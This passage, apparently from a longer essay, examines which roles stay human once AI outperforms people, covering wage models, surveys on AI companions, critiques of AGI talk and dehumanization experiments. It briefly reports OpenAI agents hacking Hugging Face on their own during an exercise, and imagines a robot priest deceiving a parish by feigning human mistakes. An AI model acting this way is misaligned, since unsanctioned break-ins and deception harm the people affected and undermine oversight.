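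People in that experiment may have picked the human deck because they wrongly expected the AI's replies to be worse, in which case the preference should fade as they read more from the AI. Or they may have known that the AI's replies were better and wanted a human's anyway. An experimenter could test which is true by telling people in advance that both replies will be word for word the same. If people would still wait a week for the human reply, a mistake about quality couldn't explain their choice.

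## Roles that need a human, and work alongside better machines

A human-only role is one that a machine cannot fill however well it performs, because being human is part of the role. Similarly, someone who would wait a week for a human's reply, knowing that a machine's would be word for word the same, wants something that a better machine can't supply. There are fewer human-only roles than one might think. Some jobs are reserved for people only by law, which legislatures can change, and others only because customers prefer a person, which they may stop doing. To test whether a role is human-only, one can ask whether a machine could do what the role is for if the law allowed it and customers had no preference for a person.

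### Contests, courts and families

Being human is part of the role of a marathon runner, because the point of the race is to find out how fast people can run. A motorcycle can cover the distance in half an hour, but it can't win the race. If the organisers admitted motorcycles, they would be holding a different event.

Chess is less straightforward, because a machine can play it by the same rules as a person. In 1988 the computer Deep Thought tied for first place with the grandmaster Tony Miles at a tournament in California. Miles took the prize money because machines were not eligible for it. A chess player therefore doesn't have to be human, but people now compete to be the human champion, a title no machine can hold.

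Jurors are human by law. In US federal courts they must be adult citizens, though Congress could change that. Whether such a change would lose anything depends on what juries are for. If a jury only has to work out what happened, a machine that weighed testimony more accurately would make a better juror. But juries also let people who live under the same laws as the defendant, and who could one day be tried themselves, decide whether the state may punish her. A machine that can't go to prison is not her peer in this sense. Jury service is the only example given in the surveys' exclusion clause, but it is a less simple case than the clause might suggest.

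A program that predicted every citizen's vote perfectly could give the correct result of an election without anyone going to the polls, but nobody would have elected the winner. Voting both measures opinion and authorises a government to rule, and a citizen with poor judgement has as much right to give that authority as a professor. A parliament could give AI systems the vote, as parliaments once gave it to women, but the systems would then be voting on their own behalf, not doing the citizens' voting better. Voters must be members of the political community, and so far all the members are human.

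Machines already make promises, but a person or company has to keep them. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate him. The law on this could change. Companies aren't human either, but they can make binding contracts, partly because they own property that a court can seize, and a legislature could let AI systems own property too. A personal promise, though, has to be kept by the person who made it. If a man promises his mother that he will visit on Sunday, neither a robot nor his brother can keep that promise by going in his place.

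Parenthood also belongs to particular people. A robot might do the night feeds, help with the homework and never lose its temper, but it couldn't replace the girl's father, just as the kind neighbour couldn't replace him at her school play. It is harder to say whether a machine could become a parent itself. The law doesn't let machines adopt, but adoption shows that parenthood doesn't require a biological tie. A child raised from birth by a robot might well regard it as her parent. Whether she was right would depend partly on whether the robot could care about her, which nobody knows how to test.

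In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* (1897), Roxane comes to love Christian for letters that Cyrano has secretly written. The letters are far better than anything Christian could write, and they mislead her because she takes them as evidence of what he is like. Letters written by an AI would have misled her in the same way. But people also send cards with verses by strangers, and the recipients rarely mind, because the sender chose and signed the card. People expect lovers to find their own words, though this is a preference that could fade. A love letter still needs somebody who is in love, who may or may not have to be human.

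Of these roles, only marathon runner and human chess champion require a human by definition. The others require a particular person or a member of a particular group, and at present these are all human.

### A better replica of a friend

Marta has been friends with Ines for twenty years. Ines is usually late, forgets birthdays and keeps telling the same stories. A company offers Marta a replica with Ines's face, voice and memories, which always behaves as Ines does on her best days. The one condition is that Marta will never see Ines again.

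If Marta values only what Ines does for her, such as making her laugh and listening to her problems, she should accept the company's offer, because the replica does all of this better. Most people would probably refuse, though, which suggests that they value the friend herself as well as what she does for them. The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly argued in *The Examined Life* (1989) that people who love someone are not looking to trade up to somebody with more of the same good qualities.

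Suppose the company makes the swap in secret. For a year, Marta is pleased that her friend now arrives on time. When she finds out, her first question will probably be where Ines is. Their evenings together were no worse than before, so she can't be upset about the replica's performance.

Marta would have the same reasons to refuse a human double of Ines, so the example doesn't depend on the replica being a machine. The example explains why she wouldn't replace Ines, but it gives her no reason to prefer a human stranger at the ticket office to a ticket machine.

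A sceptic might call her refusal mere sentiment. People also refuse to swap a wedding ring for a perfect copy, although the copy would do everything the ring does. Perhaps people became attached to individuals because good friends were hard to replace, and this habit will harm them badly once they can buy better friends.

But calling an attachment sentimental doesn't show it is a mistake. Marta has no false beliefs about the replica, and she knows what she is turning down. Ines, unlike a ring, would also be worse off, because she would lose a friend. The replica has only a copy of the memories and never sat with Marta in hospital. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argued in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003) that a shared history is itself a reason to care about somebody.

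The sceptic has a better case against a general preference for humans. A traveller who would rather buy a ticket from a person usually has no history with the clerk, and might stop caring after using the machine a few times. Marta's refusal also doesn't count against the strong thesis, because the replica is better than Ines at arriving on time and remembering birthdays.

### Whether people go on preferring people

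Chess is one of the longest-running tests of this preference. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and about ten years later programs on ordinary computers could beat anyone. Human chess has stayed popular. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million members in December 2022. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell notes that people spend more in total on watching humans play than on watching bots. They watch humans even though broadcasters show an engine's evaluation of each move, which makes a grandmaster's mistakes obvious at once.

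This is good evidence that people can enjoy a contest between humans long after machines have surpassed them. We can infer much less from it about jobs in which the customer wants a result, such as translating the supply contract.

Chess players have also tried working with better machines. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any kind of help. They beat teams that included grandmasters because they were very good at deciding which program to trust in each position. Engines have since become so strong that a human partner adds little and may well make the team worse by overruling the engine.

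Friendship is a harder case than chess, because nobody watches it as a contest. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported on the results in November. In the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion or friend, while 93% had at least one friend whom they mostly saw in person. Among people who used AI every day, half had used it for company, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*

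Among young people who had an AI companion, 45% in Australia considered it high quality, but only 12% in Poland did. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that 41% gave that rating to their in-person friendships and 26% to their online-only friendships. Gallup recruited people online without selecting them at random in 14 of the 16 countries, so the percentages may not be accurate for young people in general.

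Young people who used AI for company had about 70% higher odds of being very lonely, after Gallup adjusted for other factors. The increase in likelihood is smaller than 70%. If 20% of the others were very lonely, about 30% of those who used AI for company would be. The survey can't show whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI makes people lonelier, or whether something else explains both.

It also can't show whether AI is replacing friends. Pplware reports that only 4% of young people had online friends but none in person, and the researchers concluded that digital friendships seem to add to in-person ones. That finding is about human friends whom people contact online, and the researchers left the question open for AI.

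Adults use AI for company too. Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI models. The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University found that 15% of young adults who were dating, engaged or married regularly used chatbots that simulate a committed romantic partner. Many people would have said that only a human could fill that role. Most of these users presumably haven't left their partners, but chatbots evidently provide some of what they want from a partner.

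### Comparative advantage and its limit

In most jobs the customer mainly wants the result. People could still have work in such jobs after machines have become better at all of them, because of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo explained in 1817. Under this principle, a less productive party can still gain from doing the work in which it is least behind.

Suppose a machine with robot arms and a human worker can each do two jobs, at these hourly rates:

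| | Pages translated | Parcels packed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 100 |
| Worker | 2 | 10 |

A company has one machine, one worker and 80 parcels to pack in an eight-hour day. The machine is 500 times as fast as the worker at translating but only ten times as fast at packing. If the machine packs the parcels, it finishes in 48 minutes and translates 7,200 pages in the rest of the day, while the worker translates 16, for a total of 7,216. If the worker packs the parcels instead, the machine translates all day and produces 8,000 pages. The company gets 784 more pages by giving the worker the job in which she is least behind.

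Each hour she spends packing saves six minutes of the machine's time, enough for 100 pages. If a page sells for 10 cents, her hour is worth up to $10 to the company, even though she is worse than the machine at everything.

But her wage depends on the company having only one machine. If it can rent as many more as it likes for $1 an hour, and each packs parcels ten times as fast as she does, it will not pay her more than 10 cents an hour. Competition will also lower the price of translation. If anyone can translate 1,000 pages with a machine rented for $1, the price of a page will fall towards a tenth of a cent, and the 100 pages that an hour of her packing makes possible will be worth only 10 cents.

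Comparative advantage still holds here, and the worker may have a job, but the principle doesn't guarantee her a wage she can live on. For 10 cents she could buy 100 pages of translation, far more than the two she could produce in an hour. She could not buy much food with it unless machines had made food equally cheap, and producing food also takes land and energy.

The cap on her wage falls as machines get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall at least fourfold a year. If the rental price fell as fast, the cap would drop from 10 cents to 2.5 cents or less within a year. They also cite evidence that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023. Robot arms will probably get cheaper more slowly, so the cap should fall faster for translators than for packers.

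The cap applies only if customers accept the machine's work as a substitute and the law allows it. For example, a machine that runs faster than a marathon runner can't lower the runner's prize money, because it isn't a substitute for a human competitor.

### Two models of wages after AGI

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change as machines learn to do more of people's work. They divide jobs into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs to do them. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and this level keeps rising. The tasks complement each other, as bricks and mortar do, so as machines take over more of them, the work left to people at first becomes more valuable.

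After a certain point this reverses. Once most tasks are automated and machines are plentiful, human labour is no longer scarce, and wages fall to the cost of having a machine do the same work. This can happen while some tasks still require people.

The long-run result depends on how complex human work can get. If there is no limit, and enough of the work is very complex, there will always be work that only people can do and wages can rise forever. But human brains have finite computing power. If this limits the complexity of human work, machines eventually reach the limit and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh simulate scenarios in which machines reach it in 20 years or in five, and output grows about ten times as fast as it does without AGI. They add that wages could start growing again if machines also automated research, because new technology would make both workers and machines more productive.

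In this basic version, people keep doing some tasks only because those tasks are too complex for machines. Korinek and Suh add "nostalgic jobs", which society reserves for people although machines could do them as well or better. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. If there are enough such jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep rising.

They also give two reasons why society might not reserve these jobs for humans forever. If machines became much fairer judges than people, it would be hard to justify leaving so many cases to human error. A robot priest might also seem so human, perhaps by making a few deliberate mistakes, that nobody could tell it was a robot. The fairness argument seems stronger, because the robot priest would have to deceive the parish, and parishioners who found out might feel as Marta did about the secret replica.

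Reserving work for people also lowers economic output. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. The policy reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy forgoes almost all of the output it could have had.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that machines can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy or advancing science, bottleneck work. The rest, such as crafts, hospitality and literature, is supplementary. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

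People still do this work because, although machines could do it, their computing power is worth more elsewhere. As Fortune (2026) summarises the argument, most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to be worth replacing. In Restrepo's model, as in the parcel example, nobody earns more than the cost of the computing power that could do their work. He nevertheless expects average wages to be higher than before AGI. In his model, this cap on wages stops falling at some point because each job needs a certain minimum of computing power.

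Wages would still shrink towards zero as a share of total income, because total income keeps growing with computing power and wages do not. By Restrepo's figures, this could take a while. He puts all the world's computers at about 10^21 operations per second and one human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18. Even by the lowest estimate, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the capacity of those computers. But he also cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, and all human brains together would add less than a trillionth of a trillionth to that.

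Restrepo answers the objection that some work needs a "human touch" by arguing that enough computing power can make up for its absence. He imagines an AI that is as good as the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. Many patients probably would not. But this reasoning fails for Marta, because no improvement in the replica would make up for the loss of Ines. If people will pay for something that only a human can provide, the price of machines does not cap the wage for providing it.

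### Paying for a person

Some economists expect there to be a lot of this kind of work. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls it the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on a human providing them. He argues that people will become richer as machines make most things cheap, and that richer people spend a larger share of their money on such services. The richest fifth of American households already spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

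Imas includes teaching, nursing, childcare, therapy and hospitality in this sector, and puts its current size at nearly 50 million jobs in the United States. Probably far fewer jobs than that depend on a preference for humans. A patient may want a nurse to change a dressing only because no machine can do it yet, and might be happy with a robot that did it less painfully.

Imas and Graelin Mandel ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. People bid 44% more for a human-made print if it was the only copy than if there were others, but only 21% more for an AI-generated one, perhaps because they assumed that an AI could always make another. The result suggests that human work keeps its rarity value better, but it doesn't directly measure how much people will pay for a nurse or a teacher to be human.

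Workers' views don't settle what customers will pay for either. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about the computer-based tasks in their jobs. They favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, mostly to free up time for more valuable work. In 45.2% of occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. Only 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI in their work, and fewer than 5% of all the workers worried that it lacked human qualities.

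In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested what customers would pay for simple computer games designed by humans and by AI. Human participants designed games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions, and an AI designed others by giving the same agent a single instruction. Buyers then bid real money to play one of these games for at least a minute instead of a plain black-and-white version. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the humans'. Game developers, graphic designers and other professionals got higher quality ratings than the amateurs, but buyers still offered less for their games than for the AI's.

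The designers had not expected this result. Before they saw the AI's idea, the amateurs predicted that their own games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and the professionals predicted 17 cents more.

Across the studies, telling buyers whether a human or an AI had designed a game barely changed the AI's lead, which was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. There was no clear sign of the label effect that other researchers found for empathy and art. Buyers did not offer more for human-designed games even when they knew the designer would receive the money.

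This counts against the idea that people will pay more for almost anything a human has made. But the human designer's games were labelled as made with an AI, so they were a weak example of human work. Buyers also played for only a minute or so and never met the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that people might pay more for work by somebody they know. A regular customer may well do so for her hairdresser.

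Even a weak preference for human services could in theory keep labour's share of income high. Trammell, in the Forethought essay, gives an example in which a person's total benefit from consumption is

> 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide at most 10 units of benefit, and human services at most 1. Suppose L stays at 1 while K grows. People spend about 9% of their income on human services when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10, because by then another machine-made product is worth almost nothing to them.

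Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because machines will also invent new things to buy. Economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would spend nearly everything on songs once they had all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted. Instead, people now buy cars and smartphones, and the arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of the American economy.

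Imas replies that the comparison should include education and care as well as singers, and that he expects labour's total share of income to remain substantial, not to rise. The 1.1% does leave out most of the work he means. But people have needed human teachers and nurses because nothing else could do the work, so the current size of those professions doesn't show how much people would pay for the human element alone.

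Human services also take up customers' time. Going to a concert means missing an evening of whatever entertainment machines have invented by then, and if that is good enough, people might not go even for free. Trammell thinks this could reduce wages themselves to zero, although in the simplest models wages rise because people still have a comparative advantage in something. He doesn't predict which will happen, and argues only that labour's share of income will probably approach zero. He also warns that a few star entertainers could earn much of what is left for labour, leaving typical wages an even smaller part of the economy than labour's total share suggests.

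## Whether talk of superhuman AI misleads

People who hear that AI will be "better than humans at everything" may conclude that nobody will want a human runner, friend or hairdresser any more. That doesn't follow, even if the strong thesis is true. Critics can therefore object that the phrase is misleading without settling whether machines will outperform people at every task.

Critics say that talk of superhuman AI gives researchers a bad goal, helps companies avoid responsibility, and lowers people's regard for one another. The last claim is the easiest to test, and psychologists have begun testing it.

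### AGI as a research goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should give up AGI as its unifying aim. They describe six "traps" that make it hard to choose good research goals. They think talking about AGI makes these traps worse, though it didn't create them.

Talk of AGI can create an illusion of consensus. An investor and an engineer can both say they are working towards AGI when one means a system that makes $100 billion in profits and the other means a machine that remembers earlier conversations. Vague goals also encourage bad science. If nobody has defined "imagination", a team can claim that a model has it because the model links objects to their visual surroundings, and no experiment could prove the team wrong.

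Researchers may also treat a decision about what matters as purely technical, a trap the paper calls "presuming value-neutrality". *Unsocial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), gives the example of Google DeepMind's levels of AGI. These leave out physical tasks without explaining why, although such tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak once proposed a physical test in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar American home.

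In the "goal lottery", money, prestige or luck determines what researchers pursue. They chase top scores on popular tests because high scores bring attention, even if the tests are a poor guide to how a model performs in real use. "Generality debt" builds up when a team relies on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what the tool is for. "Normalized exclusion" means that the few companies that can afford enough computing power set the goals, and most people who will live with the results have no say.

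Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many at once, and involve more communities and academic disciplines in choosing them. A specific goal might be to build a translation system that makes no errors affecting a client's legal obligations.

They also answer the view that AGI only needs a better definition. They accept that the levels of AGI arguably avoid the illusion of consensus, and that other definitions might avoid other traps. But they argue that people usually adopt AGI as a goal to give the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also think the words "intelligence" and "general" carry so much cultural weight that careful definitions won't stop the hype. If the field must have one overarching goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings".

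That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and an investor and an engineer could also disagree about what it means. The charge of bad science has weakened too since 2025, because a general-purpose model has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and anybody with a computer can check the proof. The argument for pursuing many goals has held up better. For decades most researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, while companies invested in expert systems, so the field has lost a lot of time by backing one approach. None of this affects forecasts, since somebody can predict that machines will outperform people at every task without wanting anyone to build them.

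### Companies and responsibility

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make a more political objection. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call AGI a vague term that helps technology executives avoid accountability while collecting billions in private and public money. They give the example of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives had just passed. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1.

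The term AGI has had commercial consequences too. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own until the companies renegotiated in 2025. The agreement also limited how much computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. An engineer could check whether Microsoft had stayed within that limit, but the companies could have argued for years about what counted as AGI research.

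Part of Hanna and Bender's case is out of date. They describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words, and list autonomous science among the things AGI's believers wrongly expect of them. AI now does a good deal of science, though people still mostly choose the questions. Their objection to the idea that AI will solve social problems is stronger. They mention California governor Gavin Newsom's suggestion that AI could solve homelessness. Even a machine that designed a perfect housing policy couldn't make a city council adopt it.

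Werdmuller makes a similar point about jobs. Since AI only has to be good enough and cheap enough to replace a worker, he calls the replacement "an entirely human decision", and says that the newspaper publisher McClatchy had just made that decision in its newsrooms. The phrase "AI will take your job" leaves out the employer, who could decide otherwise. Air Canada went further by arguing that its chatbot was responsible for the chatbot's own mistake.

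The phrase "better than humans" can also falsely reassure workers, because a translator may lose her clients to a cheap machine years before any machine translates better than she does.

O'Sullivan (2025) adds in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. This doesn't fit all of them. Altman and Brockman have proposed limits on how intelligent AI becomes, which would make no sense if its progress were inevitable. But the word "will" does make a company's plan sound like a prediction of something the company doesn't control.

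Critics also complain that talk of future superintelligence distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, while others read about its present harms or its benefits, or saw no headlines. Everyone then rated the risks.

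The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, these headlines lowered the rated seriousness of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

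This is good evidence that a few headlines don't distract ordinary readers. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the evidence doesn't show whether such talk changes what regulators work on or which research gets funded. A reader can worry about two problems at once more easily than a small government office can work on both. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that talk of existential risk could distract people if it concerned only future systems and explicitly played down current harms. But it offers a simpler explanation for why investment and talk of extinction rose together: ChatGPT caused the investment, and the investment caused the worry.

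### Regard for other people

Vallor thinks the word "superhuman" erases what matters most about being human. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a similar worry, that treating AI systems as persons could make human qualities seem easy to copy and therefore less special. If these critics are right, we would expect people who read about advanced AI to think less of human beings afterward.

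In *The AI Effect* (2023), the psychologists Santoro and Monin found something closer to the opposite. They listed ten traits that people attribute to both humans and AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that people consider distinctively human, such as having relationships and being moral. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), about 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential to being human. To the psychologists' surprise, they did not rate logic or language as less essential.

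Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, did find such a drop. They told some participants that robots had reached a remarkable level of "agency", meaning the ability to think, plan and communicate, and told others that robots were still poor at these things. Participants rated agency on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those who had read about highly capable robots, 5.20 among those who had read about less capable ones, and 5.01 among those who had read nothing.

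The difference in method could explain the disagreement. Santoro and Monin asked how essential logic is to being human, while Xu and colleagues asked people to compare humans with robots on a single scale. People who learn that robots can plan may move towards the middle of that scale because planning now seems essential to robots too, even if they still think it just as important for humans. Xu and colleagues also recruited people through a Chinese survey platform, and attitudes to robots may differ between countries.

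Both experiments are about which traits people think define humanity, and people could revise that list without valuing anybody less. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, came closer to measuring how much people value others. In their first study, 195 people watched a video of the same humanoid robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it. They were also more supportive of replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their every movement, scoring 3.04 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.64 for the parkour group.

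Kim and McGill's explanation is that a robot with apparent feelings seems to belong in the same category as people. Since people still think it has much less of a mind than a human, including it in the category lowers their idea of what humans in general are like. If so, a robot that is obviously *unlike* people should not have this effect. The second study tested this by telling some of its 451 participants that the robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Participants then rated people in general on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean seeing them as less human:

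| Video | Ordinary abilities | Abilities far beyond human |
|---|---|---|
| Robot dancing | 3.32 | 2.83 |
| Robot doing parkour | 2.99 | 3.16 |

When the robot's abilities were ordinary, people who had seen it dance rated humans as less human than people who had seen it do parkour did. When its abilities were extreme, the effect reversed. In a third study, an AI therapist that responded to emotions made people seem slightly less human, but an AI that excelled only at medical diagnosis did not.

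In the fourth study, participants read that AI was either very good or very limited at understanding emotions, and later read about harsh working conditions at Amazon. They then chose an Amazon or a Costco gift card, which they had a chance of winning. Of those who had read about emotionally capable AI, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others.

These results don't contradict Santoro and Monin's. Someone can think that love is essential to being human and still care less about a warehouse worker. But Kim and McGill's findings suggest that critics of the word "superhuman" may be worried about the wrong thing. Apparent feelings in an AI lowered people's view of other humans, while excellence at diagnosis did not, and X-ray vision seemed to raise it. A chatbot that says it missed you may lower people's view of others more than an executive who says AI will be smarter than everyone.

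X-ray vision is an unusual kind of superiority, though, and none of these experiments told people that AI would outperform them at everything. The theory behind the second study also predicts a less comforting effect. People judge themselves less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan, so people who compare themselves with a superhuman AI might feel more human but less capable. A psychologist's summary of another experiment, *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, reports that exposure to ChatGPT made participants question whether the human mind is unique in its abilities to do things and to feel.

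The effects were mostly small, and participants answered within minutes of reading an article or watching a video. In Kim and McGill's first study, people who saw the dancing robot did not have a lower overall opinion of humans than the other participants. Little is known about how years of using AI affect people's view of one another, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*.

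### Why people may need to say it

Defenders of the language reply that people can't prepare for machines that surpass them if it is considered unacceptable to say that machines might. Suppose a bank lets an AI approve loans and has its staff review a sample of the decisions. The plan works if the staff are good at spotting bad loans. If the AI becomes better than the staff at that too, their reviews may add as little as a human partner now adds to a chess engine, and the bank will need another safeguard. Its managers can't discuss this problem without saying that AI may outperform people at both approving and checking loans.

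People may also need to hear about superhuman AI because they underestimate machines. In Santoro and Monin's survey of 200 people, respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 traits, including "doing computations". Forecasters have also mostly underestimated AI in recent years.

Werdmuller thinks that people are safe from a "science fiction super intelligence that has so far not manifested". But its absence so far is a poor reason to feel safe from it, especially when companies are spending billions to build it. *Big bang, low bar* criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The paper argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. A 1% chance of a million deaths is as bad, on average, as 10,000 certain deaths.

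Bengio has pointed out that AI could be a serious threat without surpassing people at every task. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that it could threaten humanity's existence without reaching human level. A program that was very good at designing viruses and bad at everything else might be enough. OpenAI's agents did not surpass people at every task either, but Suleyman has warned about an incident in which they acted on their own to hack the AI company Hugging Face during an exercise, as TRT Haber's *Microsoft* reports.

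This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine without feelings can't be dangerous, but it also weakens the case for saying "better than humans at everything". If a machine can be dangerous while people still outperform it at most things, then writers can usually warn about the specific abilities that make it dangerous. The broader claim is needed mainly for plans like the bank's, which assume that people will always remain better at something that lets them control the machine.

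### Other wordings

Small differences in how people describe AI can change how others react to it. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience*, found that people saw an AI as more threatening when it was described as autonomous than when it was described as sentient, though describing it as sentient changed their reactions more on average.

Some critics would rather call AI a tool. The Oxford Internet Institute has published an argument for this, on the grounds that how people talk about AI influences how they design and regulate it. The word "tool" reminds people that somebody chose to use the machine and can answer for the result. It is less helpful for describing OpenAI's agents, because ordinary tools do not carry out break-ins by themselves.

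A more informative description names the task, the measure, the human comparator and the cost. For example, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) predicts "medical superintelligence" within a few years and cites MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles it attempted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20%. A fuller description would add that the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, which they would normally use for a difficult case. The result is still impressive, but it doesn't show that doctors get four out of five diagnoses wrong in ordinary practice.

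But such precise statements usually describe what machines can already do. In August 2026, it was accurate to say that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but this was a very poor guide to the situation in November. A speaker can avoid this problem by making an equally precise forecast that people can later check, such as that by 2030 AI will translate contracts with fewer serious errors than a specialist with twenty years' experience, at a tenth of the price.

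Suleyman's alternative is "humanist superintelligence", which he defines as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He says it should not be "designed to beat all humans at all tasks", but should tend towards particular fields such as medicine and clean energy, with limits on its autonomy. He calls a superintelligence that improves itself and sets its own goals an "anti-goal", according to NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control*. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people would keep such a system safe.

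The phrase makes clear whom the machine is supposed to serve, which "better than humans at everything" leaves out. It also emphasizes the choice of what to build. But it doesn't specify how capable the machine would be or who would decide whether it was serving people. Suleyman's examples are less limited than his definition suggests. One is a companion for everyone that would help people learn, get things done and feel supported, which covers a large part of life. Such a companion might also be the kind of emotionally responsive AI that made Kim and McGill's participants see other people as less human.

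Suleyman says he rejects the idea of a race to AGI, though Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) took the launch as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in that race. He also promised AI that would "support and grow human roles, not take them away". Three months later, he predicted that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers within 12 to 18 months. Faster, Please's *AI's superintelligence gamble* complains that he didn't make clear whether AI would be able to do this work or would actually be doing it in most companies. If he meant the latter, he would need to explain which roles would grow, and whether a system that left most accountants without work would still count as humanist.
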